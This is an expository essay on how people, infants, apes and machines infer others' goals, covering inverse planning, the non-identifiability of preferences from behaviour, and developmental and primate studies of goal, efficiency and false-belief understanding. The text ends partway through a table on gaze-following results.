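# Language, testimony and teaching in working out what others intend

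## Why behaviour alone leaves intentions open

Goal attribution is judging what an agent is trying to bring about, for example that a stranger sprinting down the platform wants to catch the train. Psychologists study how people make such judgements. Economists make them formally when they infer what consumers want from what they buy, and computer scientists try to build machines that can make them. All of them face the problem that one piece of behaviour usually fits more than one aim. People learn about each other's aims by watching, but also by being told, through words, signals such as eye contact, and demonstrations. How much they learn each way is an open question, and it bears on whether a machine could learn what people want by observation alone.

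*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a hand of poker. Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em, and the five cards they share are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. That is unlikely, but he has been playing this hand with great confidence. Alice can fold and give up the pot, or call and let the better hand take the money, and she decides to call.

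Alice may have called because she wants the money, trusts the odds and expects to win. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big, in which case she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens and calls in order to lose. Her call does rule out two other combinations of belief and aim. She would have folded if she wanted the money and believed Bob had the tens, or if she wanted Bob and trusted the odds. The two combinations that remain give her opposite aims in this hand.

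Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how little the call has taught anyone. Suppose an observer who knows poker players starts out 90% confident that Alice wants money and gives 10% to the idea that she wants Bob. Suppose also that either aim, together with the belief that goes with it, makes calling certain. Then

$$P(\text{money} \mid \text{call}) = \frac{1 \times 0.9}{1 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

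Evidence changes the probabilities of two rival hypotheses only when one predicts it better than the other, and here both predict the call equally well. A thousand more hands of exactly this kind would leave the observer at 0.9, and a second observer who started at 0.5 would stay there.

### Inverse planning

The calculation above is a small case of inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would have made the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the idea the form that psychologists now use. Planning runs from a goal to a series of actions. An observer runs it backwards:

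$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}).$$

The last term is the prior, how likely each goal was before anyone moved. The term before it depends on a theory of how agents with a given goal behave. For this, Baker and colleagues use what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality: agents tend to pick the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe. The model allows for exceptions by making the probability of an action rise exponentially with its expected value, at a rate set by a parameter β. With β at 2, a value that fitted people's judgements well in one of their experiments, an agent is about seven times as likely to take an action that saves one step as to take the alternative. The higher β is, the less often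 the agent strays from the best route.

In that experiment, sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The animation paused partway, and the watchers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall between the dot and the goals had a gap. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated B much less likely early on, since a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut. The inverse-planning model also rated B less likely, for the same reason. The best-fitting version of the model allowed goals to change occasionally along the way.

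Researchers still use this approach. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the exponential rule but infers an agent's beliefs along with its goal, as Alice's case requires. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a model that drops any goal whose probability falls below 0.1. It would keep Alice's desire for Bob, which has a probability of exactly 0.1.

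Baker and colleagues call the backwards inference from behaviour to goals ill-posed, meaning that the data do not fix the answer without strong prior knowledge. Their opening example shows why. A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who allows her only a single fixed goal has to conclude that she is pursuing it erratically, with a low β. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind. If people run errands on the way to somewhere else, she may have just posted a letter. Each reading involves a judgement about both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and the observer can reach a different conclusion about one by revising the other.

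### What more watching can settle

Alice's aim in the poker hand is unclear mainly because the observer has seen so little of her. Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, could show whether she wants Bob or money. Suppose she sees his two tens and calls anyway. If an Alice who wants money would do that one time in twenty, and an Alice who wants Bob nineteen times in twenty, that single hand raises the probability that she wants Bob from 0.1 to about 0.68.

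Further observation can resolve much of the ambiguity that economists and computer scientists face when they infer what people want from their behaviour. This task is called structural estimation in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning. Both fields describe wants with a reward function, a formal statement of how much an agent wants each outcome or action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, lists as a shared problem that several reward functions can account for the same choices. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change which option is best. Other cases matter because two people who make the same choices today might choose differently when prices or circumstances change. The remedy then is to observe them in more varied circumstances. Skalse and Abate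 (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that combining observations from several environments narrows the range of possible reward functions.

The remedy works because the observer has already assumed how wants lead to actions. Rawat and Rust state that both fields assume people maximise expected reward, with random shocks that make their choices look noisy to an observer. Without that assumption, there is a different ambiguity that more observation cannot reduce.

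### Planners, rewards and the pairs that fit

Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent as a reward function, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is one hypothesis about the agent, and it fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour. This condition is written $p(R) = \pi$, where the policy $\pi$ lists what the agent does in every possible situation.

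They then give the observer far more knowledge than any real observer has. The observer knows the whole of $\pi$, including Alice's conduct in every hand she could ever play and every evening afterwards, and can predict her perfectly. Even so, for every reward function, some planner makes it fit her behaviour. The proof takes the planner to be the rule "do $\pi$, whatever the reward". The following three pairs of planner and reward are absurd, yet consistent with everything Alice does.

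The indifferent pair combines that planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this hypothesis, Alice wants nothing, and she calls, folds, flirts and goes home simply because those are the things she does.

The greedy pair combines a planner that always takes the action with the most immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. Under this pair, Alice is perfectly rational, and her only desire is to do exactly what she does in each situation. If she misreads a card and loses her savings, the pair implies that she wanted to misread it.

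The anti-greedy pair turns both halves round. Alice hates doing what she does, and her planner unfailingly picks the action she hates most.

That last trick works on any pair of planner and reward function, including the one that most people would endorse. For any planner $p$, define its negative $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. If "Alice wants money and pursues it fairly well" fits all her behaviour, so does "Alice wants to be rid of money and is exactly as bad at that as the first Alice is good at getting it". Glimpsing Bob's cards does not separate the two, because both Alices react to the glimpse in the same way. In a blog post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong makes the point about love, arguing that an Alice who wants Bob could behave in every situation like the Alice who wants money.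 Her behaviour does not rule this out, although no one would recognise her as a normal human being.

All these pairs make the same predictions, but the choice between them matters when someone wants to act on the answer. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, in which economists estimated drivers' preferences to compute who would gain if the government cut that tax and raised the one on petrol. Someone who took the Danes to be indifferent would find every tax equally good, and someone who took their preferences to be the opposite of what they were would recommend whatever harmed them most. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to put a bound on the damage. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent could have secured and the reward it did secure. Whatever a machine does without knowing the true reward function, there is some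 reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Two papers show the same obstacle in other settings. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit using two possible worlds that generate identical records but in which a person prefers different actions. A procedure that uses only the record has the same probability of giving each answer in both worlds. The probabilities of the two correct answers add up to at most one, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time in at least one world, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) deals with people who compare options in pairs. If someone picks the first of two options four times in five, they may like it better, they may be barely attending and picking the first out of habit, or they may dislike it but have a habit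 strong enough to outweigh the dislike. For any set of preferences, the paper gives a formula for the habits that would reproduce the choices exactly.

### Why simplicity does not remove them

An observer of Alice may not be able to rule out the absurd pairs by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and find that the absurd pairs are among the simplest available.

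If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$, so a program for the pair needs only a few more symbols to become a program for $\pi$. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The three absurd pairs come within a few symbols of that minimum, because each adds only a short instruction to $\pi$: ignore the reward function, reward compliance with $\pi$, or reverse the signs of both planner and reward. The negated version of the sensible pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible pair. A sketched proof gives the same result for the absurd pairs when a program's running time counts as well as its length.

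The argument works only if the sensible pair of planner and reward takes longer to describe than the absurd ones, which has been argued for but not proved. A sensible account of a person has to say which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. This effect, called anchoring, seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner for those people would have to include the size of such effects, and the policy $\pi$ alone does not label any of them as errors. Judgements of what counts as an error also vary. They differed between Americans and Indians explaining the same conduct in one study, and a single person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Choosing the sensible account therefore requires information about whoever is choosing.

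This leaves a gap, which is presumably why the authors call the claim a conjecture. The sensible pair may be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so something simpler need not generate it. If brains work by wanting things and planning for them clumsily, the shortest program for everything Alice does might be the sensible pair, with the absurd pairs slightly longer.

That objection doesn't rule out the negated pair, which needs only the sensible pair and two minus signs. Even a small difference in length could matter under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, since a pair ten bits longer would start at odds of about a thousand to one against. But the lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant bounding the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. There is no agreed definition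 of a reasonable language, and a person who picks one in which the sensible pair is shorter has already decided, on other grounds, that it is the better account.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a decision of that sort a normative assumption, meaning one that can't be derived from observed behaviour and that favours one planner-reward pair over others that fit equally well. The exponential rule in inverse planning is a normative assumption because it fixes the planner before the observer has seen anything. The everyday belief that alcohol makes people worse at getting what they want is another. Such assumptions can be wrong, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Hong and colleagues that in some settings an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

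### Why people agree all the same

People constantly judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and their conclusions largely match. Armstrong notes, for example, that people usually agree on whether someone is angry and on whether drink is clouding someone's judgement. Agreement is far from perfect, as the differences between Americans and Indians show, but it is much better than chance, even though the impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines.

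Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share normative assumptions that they have not learned from observation. Shared assumptions would explain why people agree about what others want, whether the assumptions came from evolution or upbringing, and infants seem to expect efficient action from a very early age. Armstrong is optimistic enough to propose that machines should copy the assumptions. A commenter on his post objected that the rules people use to interpret one another are as hard to infer from behaviour as people's wants are. Armstrong conceded that extracting the rules is no easier, but said he did not think either task was insoluble.

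The other answer is that people agree because they have been told. This may apply even to the maze experiment, where the agreement seems to rest on watching alone. Before the first animation, Baker and colleagues told every participant that the dots were intelligent aliens, that each was heading for a goal, and that they could pass through gaps but not walls. Participants inferred the rest well, but they already knew from the instructions that there was an agent with a goal and what the possible goals were. Schwarzer and colleagues similarly avoid the planner-reward problem for robots by training a system on examples of behaviour already paired with the right reward function, so that it never has to guess the planner. Somebody has to supply those reward functions, since they do not come from the behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues also note that people often act to communicate a goal rather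 than to achieve it, as when they gesture.

Telling takes several forms. Testimony is what a person says, taken as a source of knowledge, as when Alice confides to a friend that she was hoping to lose. An ostensive cue is a signal, such as eye contact or calling someone's name, that marks an act as addressed to someone. A pedagogical demonstration is an action performed partly so that a watcher will learn from it, as when a cook folds a dumpling slowly, turned towards an apprentice. These are all behaviour too, and Alice would make the same confession if she had wanted to win but always said the reverse of what she wanted. The friend who believes her is also assuming that speakers usually say what they believe about their own aims.

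## What apes and infants infer from action without language

Researchers can study goal attribution without testimony in infants and apes, who cannot ask people what they are doing or understand much of an answer. By about 12 months, infants use what a person says, as well as the person's past choices and expressions, to predict which of two objects the person will take, according to *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*. The most useful studies therefore involve infants younger than that.

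Psychologists cannot interview apes or infants, so most studies measure where or how long they look. Looking-time studies rely on infants' tendency to look longer at events they did not expect. Anticipatory-looking studies use an eye-tracking camera to record where the viewer looks before the agent acts. Anticipatory looking is the harder test because the viewer has to predict the action before it happens, rather than only be surprised afterwards.

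### Reaching for one thing and not another

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed 6- and 9-month-old infants a hand that reached across a table with two objects on it, grasped one and stayed there. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this field, reports that she repeated the reach until the infants' looking time had dropped to a set level, then swapped the two objects. The hand now either reached for the same object in its new place or followed its old path to the other object. The infants looked longer when it took the other object.

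On Woodward's reading, the infants thought the hand was reaching for a particular object, so a change of object surprised them more than a change of path. Before the toys swapped places, "it reaches to the left" and "it reaches for that toy" fitted every reach equally well, so the reaches could not have taught the infants that the toy mattered more than the side. If Woodward is right, they already tended to think of a reach in terms of its object.

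Other researchers have since found the Woodward effect (the term used in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*) with people who point at, poke, lift or only look at things. As the article's title indicates, infants can also attribute a goal to an agent without having seen it prefer one thing to another. *The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) describes related experiments with only one object, in which infants treated the agent as having a goal if it made a detour to reach the object or opened a box to get it.

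Researchers disagree about which moving things infants credit with goals. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, describe the two main positions. On one view, infants begin with human actions, especially those they can perform themselves. On the other, they attribute goals to anything that behaves like an agent, for example by starting to move on its own or by reaching the same end in different ways. Liu (2021) proposed that 3-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things, are unsure whether reaching is an intentional action, and tested whether they could understand that it is without practice at reaching. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, argues that infants do not need first-hand experience, because they can work out the goals of reaches they have never made.

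### The efficiency assumption

Infants also expect agents not to waste effort. Gergely and colleagues reported in 1995 that infants expect an agent to go round an obstacle in its way, but to move straight to its goal when nothing is in the way. Baker and colleagues built this expectation, known as the efficiency assumption or the principle of rationality, into inverse planning. More recent experiments have found it with other animations. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent took the harder of two ways to the same goal, and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one.

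An observer who assumes that an agent acts efficiently can learn how much the agent wants something as well as what it wants. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants do this in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In their films, a circle approached a square or a triangle, and a barrier fell in its path each time. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a tall one. Then the circle appeared between the two shapes, with no barriers, and went to one of them.

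Liu and colleagues assume that the observer thinks of the circle as maximising utility, $U$, which is the reward $R$ of the state it reaches minus the cost $C$ of the action that gets it there:

$$U(A, S) = R(S) - C(A).$$

Suppose that staying put is worth nothing to the circle. It jumped the medium barrier for the triangle, so the triangle must be worth more to it than that jump costs. It refused the same jump for the square, so the square must be worth less. Therefore

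$$R(\text{square}) < C(\text{medium jump}) < R(\text{triangle}),$$

and the circle should choose the triangle when both are equally easy to reach. In the researchers' full model, the circle only tends to take the better option, so an observer ends up with probabilities instead of a strict ordering.

The infants behaved as though they had drawn this conclusion, and looked longer when the circle went to the square. But higher barriers also mean longer and faster jumps, and infants might have responded to those instead. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness to control for distance and speed. Infants could still have been tracking how far upwards the circle would go, so a third version used gaps in the floor. Infants first saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter.

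| Obstacle | Infants (10 months old) | Looking when the circle chose the square | Looking when it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Each result is modest on its own, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.019, and the results for ramps and gaps come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. But across all 80 infants, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also compared their model with simpler ones that tracked only costs, only rewards, or surface cues to either. Only the full model accounted for all their results and several earlier ones.

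The experiments covered only one kind of goal, approaching another character, and one kind of difficulty, physical effort. Liu and colleagues left open whether infants also weigh mental effort or risk. *Dangerous Ground* has since reported that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### Reading a person's goal from context

In 1997, the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood the intentions or mental states of others. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes the experiments that have since persuaded most researchers, including Tomasello, that great apes understand others' goals.

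In a study by Call and colleagues, a man repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a glass panel but sometimes failed to. On some trials he was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. On others he was unable, because he dropped the food and it rolled back to him, or because he could not force it through a small hole. Each unwilling act was matched with unable acts in which the food moved, and the man looked, in much the same way. The chimpanzees became frustrated or impatient when he was unwilling and waited patiently when he was unable. Sirois and colleagues cite a study by Behne and colleagues in which infants as young as 9 months made the same distinction.

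The man's behaviour still varied a little with his goal, so the chimpanzees could have been reacting to his movements. In 2012, Buttelmann and colleagues ruled this out by having the experimenter do the same thing in both conditions and changing only what happened beforehand. In their first study, which tested all four great ape species, a man twirled a piece of metal on top of a box that the ape knew held food. In one condition, the apes had already seen him fiddle with the locks and latches of other boxes, open them and hand out the food inside. In the other, he had fiddled with the boxes without opening them and given the apes food from his pocket. The apes tended to wait longer when he had opened the earlier boxes, presumably because they thought he was trying to open this one too.

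The second study involved only chimpanzees. A man on a stool gave the chimpanzee food, and a second bucket of food stood some metres away. When he stood up and turned towards that bucket, the chimpanzees rushed there ahead of him. In the other condition, something happened in the direction of the bucket before he stood up, such as a call from a walkie-talkie or someone throwing him a clipboard that landed short. He then stood and turned exactly as before, but the chimpanzees stayed where they were for longer. Tomasello argues that they expected him to fetch the walkie-talkie or clipboard.

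The man stands and turns the same way whether he is going to the bucket or the clipboard, so his movement, like Alice's call, is not evidence for one goal over the other. But the thrown clipboard raises the prior probability that he will go and pick it up. The chimpanzees could use that information only because they already had some idea of what people do about dropped objects.

These two results could have simpler explanations. An ape could learn that food tends to appear after this man has handled a lid, without crediting him with a goal, and a strange noise might hold a chimpanzee's attention for its own sake. Tomasello relies on the variety of experiments that support the same conclusion, not on any single one.

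Chimpanzees raised by humans copied a person who turned on a light with his foot, but not when his hands were full, which suggests they understood that he then had to use his foot. In a related test with tools, only orangutans took account of whether the person had been free to choose. An ape that makes this distinction expects people not to do things the hard way without a reason, which is a form of the efficiency assumption. Apes' skill at reading goals does not extend to every gesture. Tomasello (2022) notes in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that they generally fail to find hidden food when a person points to the right bucket.

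### Acting on a mistaken belief

As in Alice's case, we often can't infer an agent's goal without knowing what the agent believes. Apes long seemed unable to understand that someone could hold a false belief, because they failed tests in which they had to make a choice based on someone's false belief.

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) used eye-tracking instead. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a film in which a man saw King Kong, an ape-like character, hide in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moved to the other haystack, either while the man was watching or after he had left, and ran away before the man came back to search for him. The man therefore had a false belief about where King Kong was, while the apes watching the film knew that both haystacks were empty.

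Krupenye and colleagues recorded which haystack each ape looked at first while the man walked towards the middle. Of 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of those looked first at the one where the man should have believed King Kong was. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. In a second film, the man was looking for a stone that King Kong had stolen and hidden in one of two boxes. Of 22 apes, 17 looked first at the box where the man should have believed the stone was, which would happen by chance about one time in sixty. Among the 29 apes that saw both films, the overall preference was stronger still (p = 0.001).

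Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that an ape could pass without any idea of belief, by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. A later experiment by Kano and colleagues makes that rule harder to apply. BBC Science Focus' *Great apes understand others' point of view* describes how the apes first got to know a barrier that always looked the same from a distance. Up close, one group found that it was see-through and the other that it was opaque. They then watched a film in which a man hid behind such a barrier while someone removed an object he would later look for. An ape could work out whether the man had seen this only from its own experience of the barrier. According to Tomasello, the apes did use that experience, as chimpanzees had in an earlier competition for food. An ape could still apply the rule about where people last saw things, but only if it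 understood what the man could see.

Tomasello is not convinced that apes understand beliefs. He objects that an animal can show looking patterns without comparing the other's view with the actual situation, and that apes have consistently failed when they had to respond to a false belief with an action. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), including Tomasello, had reported a partial exception, in which apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false.

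### How well the results replicate

Krupenye and colleagues took their design from Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), who reported data from 20 children aged 25 months, ten in each condition. Kampis, Karman and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, using the original films. Two of the original researchers took part. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. The failure with children removes one of the main reasons for trusting the method, but it does not prove that the ape result is wrong, and the apes saw different, livelier films.

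ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that pools samples to test well-known findings about infants, has examined a simpler ability. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether viewers expect different things of an agent who knows something than of one who does not. The looks of 703 adults differed between the two conditions as predicted, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. In the pilot studies, however, toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent was going, which requires only a grasp of its goal. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports the same kind of anticipation in an online study of 125 toddlers of that age, though at a slightly lower rate than in the laboratory.

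Some false-belief results have replicated better. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports an online replication in which infants watched rabbits that wanted a toy. Infants preferred to look at a rabbit that opened the new box when the rabbits knew the toy was there, and at one that opened the original box when the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in it. The preferences were small, at 58% and 57% of looking time, but both were statistically significant.

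It is unclear whether infants younger than 18 months even anticipate goals. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward gave 11-month-olds an anticipatory version of Woodward's experiment, in which the hand stopped before it was clear which way it would go. The infants looked ahead to the familiar object in its new place. Ganglmayer and colleagues investigated why other studies had not found this. They ran five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, beginning with an animated fish and changing one feature at a time until they had a human hand and the closest copy they could make of Cannon and Woodward's procedure, with new films because the originals were unavailable. A second laboratory tested 104 people, who were 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. Infants did not anticipate the goal in any of the experiments. They expected the fish or the hand to take its usual path.

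Older children may do little better. Zimmer cites a 2024 paper by Gönül and colleagues which, according to its title, found that preschoolers also expect an agent to repeat its previous path rather than pursue its previous goal. *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints* reports that only adults adjust their predictions to what the situation allows an agent to do. This is a problem for the view that the efficiency assumption guides infants' predictions from moment to moment.

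One possible explanation is that infants have the right expectation but cannot use it quickly enough. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, compared looking time with predictive gaze and found that the two measures gave different results in infants. Sirois and colleagues, however, repeated Woodward's looking-time experiment with 30 nine-month-olds and added the combinations her design had left out, such as the familiar toy in its familiar place. How long the infants looked depended mainly on whether the hand took its familiar path, whichever toy it grasped. Seven teams then analysed recordings of the infants' pupils, which widen when something catches their interest. Two teams found no significant effects, and the other five found inconsistent ones. Thirty infants are too few to overturn a result that other groups have found in many variations, but the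 study gives reason to doubt how dependable this famous effect is.

Sirois and colleagues also describe a computer model by Gumbsch and colleagues that learns the statistical patterns of events and comes to look ahead to goals, although nothing in it represents a goal. Infants who have watched thousands of reaches at home could have learned in a similar way. This explanation works less well for Liu and colleagues' circle, since ten-month-olds presumably have little experience of watching shapes refuse to jump over obstacles.

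*Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions* used Cannon and Woodward's design and reports that 22 apes looked ahead to the familiar object when a hand reached for it, but made no prediction for a mechanical claw. Apes may be better at this than one-year-old humans. But 22 is a small sample for a design that failed to replicate in infants, so this result should count for less until another group has repeated it.

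### What these tasks test

In nearly all these experiments, the agent wants one of two things, and both are in view. The hand can take either toy, the circle can approach either shape, and the man can search either haystack. Infants and apes receive no instructions, unlike the adults in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, but the experimenter still limits the possible goals by choosing which objects to show them. In an ordinary room, a man who stands up might be stretching, going home or avoiding a conversation, and many goals, such as paying off a debt, are not visible objects.

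The inferences in these experiments also depend on assuming that agents act efficiently, most clearly in the case of Liu and colleagues' circle. An observer can infer from its jumps how much it values the triangle only by assuming that it weighs rewards against costs sensibly. A circle that disliked the triangle even more than the square, enjoyed effort, and always did whatever it liked least would still jump the medium barrier to the triangle, refuse the tall one and go to the triangle on level ground. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair, and no sequence of jumps would rule it out.

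An infant who held that perverse theory would also look longer when the circle went to the square, because both theories predict the same action and looking time shows only which action the infant expected. Psychologists reasonably assume that infants think the circle wants the triangle, but they are then interpreting the infants in the same way that the infants are supposed to interpret the circle. There are also more ordinary ambiguities. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* gives two possible explanations for its finding. The toddlers may have thought that a harder climb called for more help, or they may have inferred that the character facing it had a stronger desire to reach the top.

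A cartoon circle has no desires for the infants to discover. Their answer counts as correct because it matches what the filmmakers intended. The results are evidence that infants interpret such a scene as adults do, but they cannot show that this way of interpreting behaviour is accurate for real people.

Such agreement is still informative. If ten-month-olds already expect agents to spend more effort on what they value more, they cannot have learned this from verbal explanations, which they are too young to understand. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's view that shared assumptions help to explain why people agree. The origin of these assumptions is less clear. Liu and colleagues say that infants might acquire theirs by watching others and moving their own bodies, or have them from the beginning. If the evidence from apes holds up, some of the assumptions may be older than the human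 species.

The study of unwilling and unable experimenters comes closest to the problem of separating what an agent wants from how well the agent pursues it. When a man drops a chimpanzee's food, his movements alone do not settle whether he meant to. A chimpanzee that waits patiently treats the drop as a failure. Apes do not always make this judgement. In an earlier experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees showed no preference between a person who spilled their juice by accident and one who deliberately poured it on the floor.

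## Eye contact, pointing and other signals that an act is addressed to someone

Most of the agents that infants and apes watched in these experiments were trying to get an object, such as a toy or a bucket of food. People also act to change what a watcher knows or does. A woman at a bus stop who points down the road wants the man beside her to see the bus. To understand her, he has to infer an aim that involves him.

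### A hand extended towards a box

The philosopher Paul Grice wrote in 1957 that a person who means something by a gesture intends it to affect someone, and also intends that person to recognise this. Dark clouds mean rain, but nobody intends them to. *Meaning as mentalization* (Forgács, 2024) reviews later work by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, which separates two intentions. When a woman gestures to tell a man that the bus is coming, her informative intention is to get that across, and her communicative intention is for him to recognise the attempt. He has understood her once he recognises both, even if he doesn't believe her.

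Suppose two closed boxes are on a table, one of them contains food, and a woman extends her hand towards the left one. An observer can take this as a reach and infer, as in inverse planning, that she wants what is in the left box, since that goal would make the reach sensible. If she seems to know where the food is, the observer can conclude that it is in the left box. This works whether she is friendly or a rival, since the reach provides the same information either way.

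The observer can also take her movement as a point. On this reading, she wants the observer to look at the left box and to realise that she wants this, but this doesn't explain why the box matters. It might contain the food, or it might be about to fall off the table. The observer has to work out what she thinks is worth showing and assume that she is trying to help. If they have been hunting for the food together, she most likely means that she has found it and the observer can have it.

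Halina, Liebal and Tomasello (2018), in *The goal of ape pointing*, list signs that distinguish an ape's pointing from a failed reach. The ape looks back and forth between the object and the other individual, waits for a response, and seems satisfied when the other acts on the object. It also points only when someone else is there.

Eye contact is ordinary Bayesian evidence. Suppose a woman looks at the observer nine times out of ten when she is pointing and one time in ten when she is reaching. An observer who began with even odds would be 90% confident after such a look that she was pointing. Alice's call in the poker hand, by contrast, did not change the odds.

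Adults use more than eye contact to judge whether someone is addressing them. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* (Flatebø, Óturai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passer-by who says "Hi. How are you?" while passing someone waiting for a bus. The person waiting turns and smiles, but the passer-by keeps walking, avoids eye contact, laughs for no apparent reason and says something in a foreign language. The person then notices an earpiece and concludes that the greeting was for someone else.

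### Natural pedagogy

In *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, Csibra proposes that infants can detect that someone is addressing them before they work out what the person wants to convey. He thinks they do this by responding to a few special signals. The main candidates are eye contact, the high and varied pitch that adults use with babies, and quick responses to what the infant does, as in turn-taking.

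Csibra and György Gergely built a theory of learning, natural pedagogy, on this idea. They argue that infants take these signals to mean that a knowledgeable person is about to teach them something. If so, infants should follow an adult's gaze more readily after such a signal, because they expect the gaze to lead to whatever the adult is communicating about. They should also learn more about the object they find there, and take what they learn as generally true instead of as a fact about that one adult. Tomasello, as Forgács describes his view, explains early communication by cooperation instead of special signals. On this view, infants begin to understand pointing at around 9 to 12 months because they can share goals and attention with a partner.

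Infants notice these signals. According to Flatebø and colleagues, newborns prefer to look at faces that make eye contact, and by four and a half months infants turn towards the sound of their own name. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants developing understanding of social gaze*, say that from three months infants smile at eye contact and smile less when the other person looks away, but that these responses leave it unclear what infants understand by a gaze.

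### Following an adult's gaze

Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, tested the first prediction. Infants of about six months watched videos of an actor who turned towards one of two objects. They tended to look at the same object if the actor had first made eye contact or spoken to them in the way adults speak to babies, but not if an animation had covered the actor's face instead. The animation attracted attention without addressing the infant, so Csibra and Gergely took the result to mean that the signals themselves enable infants to follow a gaze.

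Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, objected that the animation could have distracted infants from the actor. They chose shivering as an alternative because it was eye-catching, came from the actor and addressed nobody. An eye-tracker recorded where 22 six-month-olds looked as a woman raised her head, performed one of five actions for about two seconds, and then turned to one of two toys. Each infant saw each action four times. The researchers counted how often an infant's first look away from her face went to the toy she was looking at, and subtracted the times it went to the other toy.

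| What the woman did before turning | Time infants looked at her face | Test of whether they followed her gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the infant | 1.46 s | p = 0.022 |
| Shivered, looking down | 1.50 s | p = 0.027 |
| Nodded, looking down | 1.50 s | p = 0.051 |
| Looked at the infant and nodded | 1.57 s | p = 0.052 |
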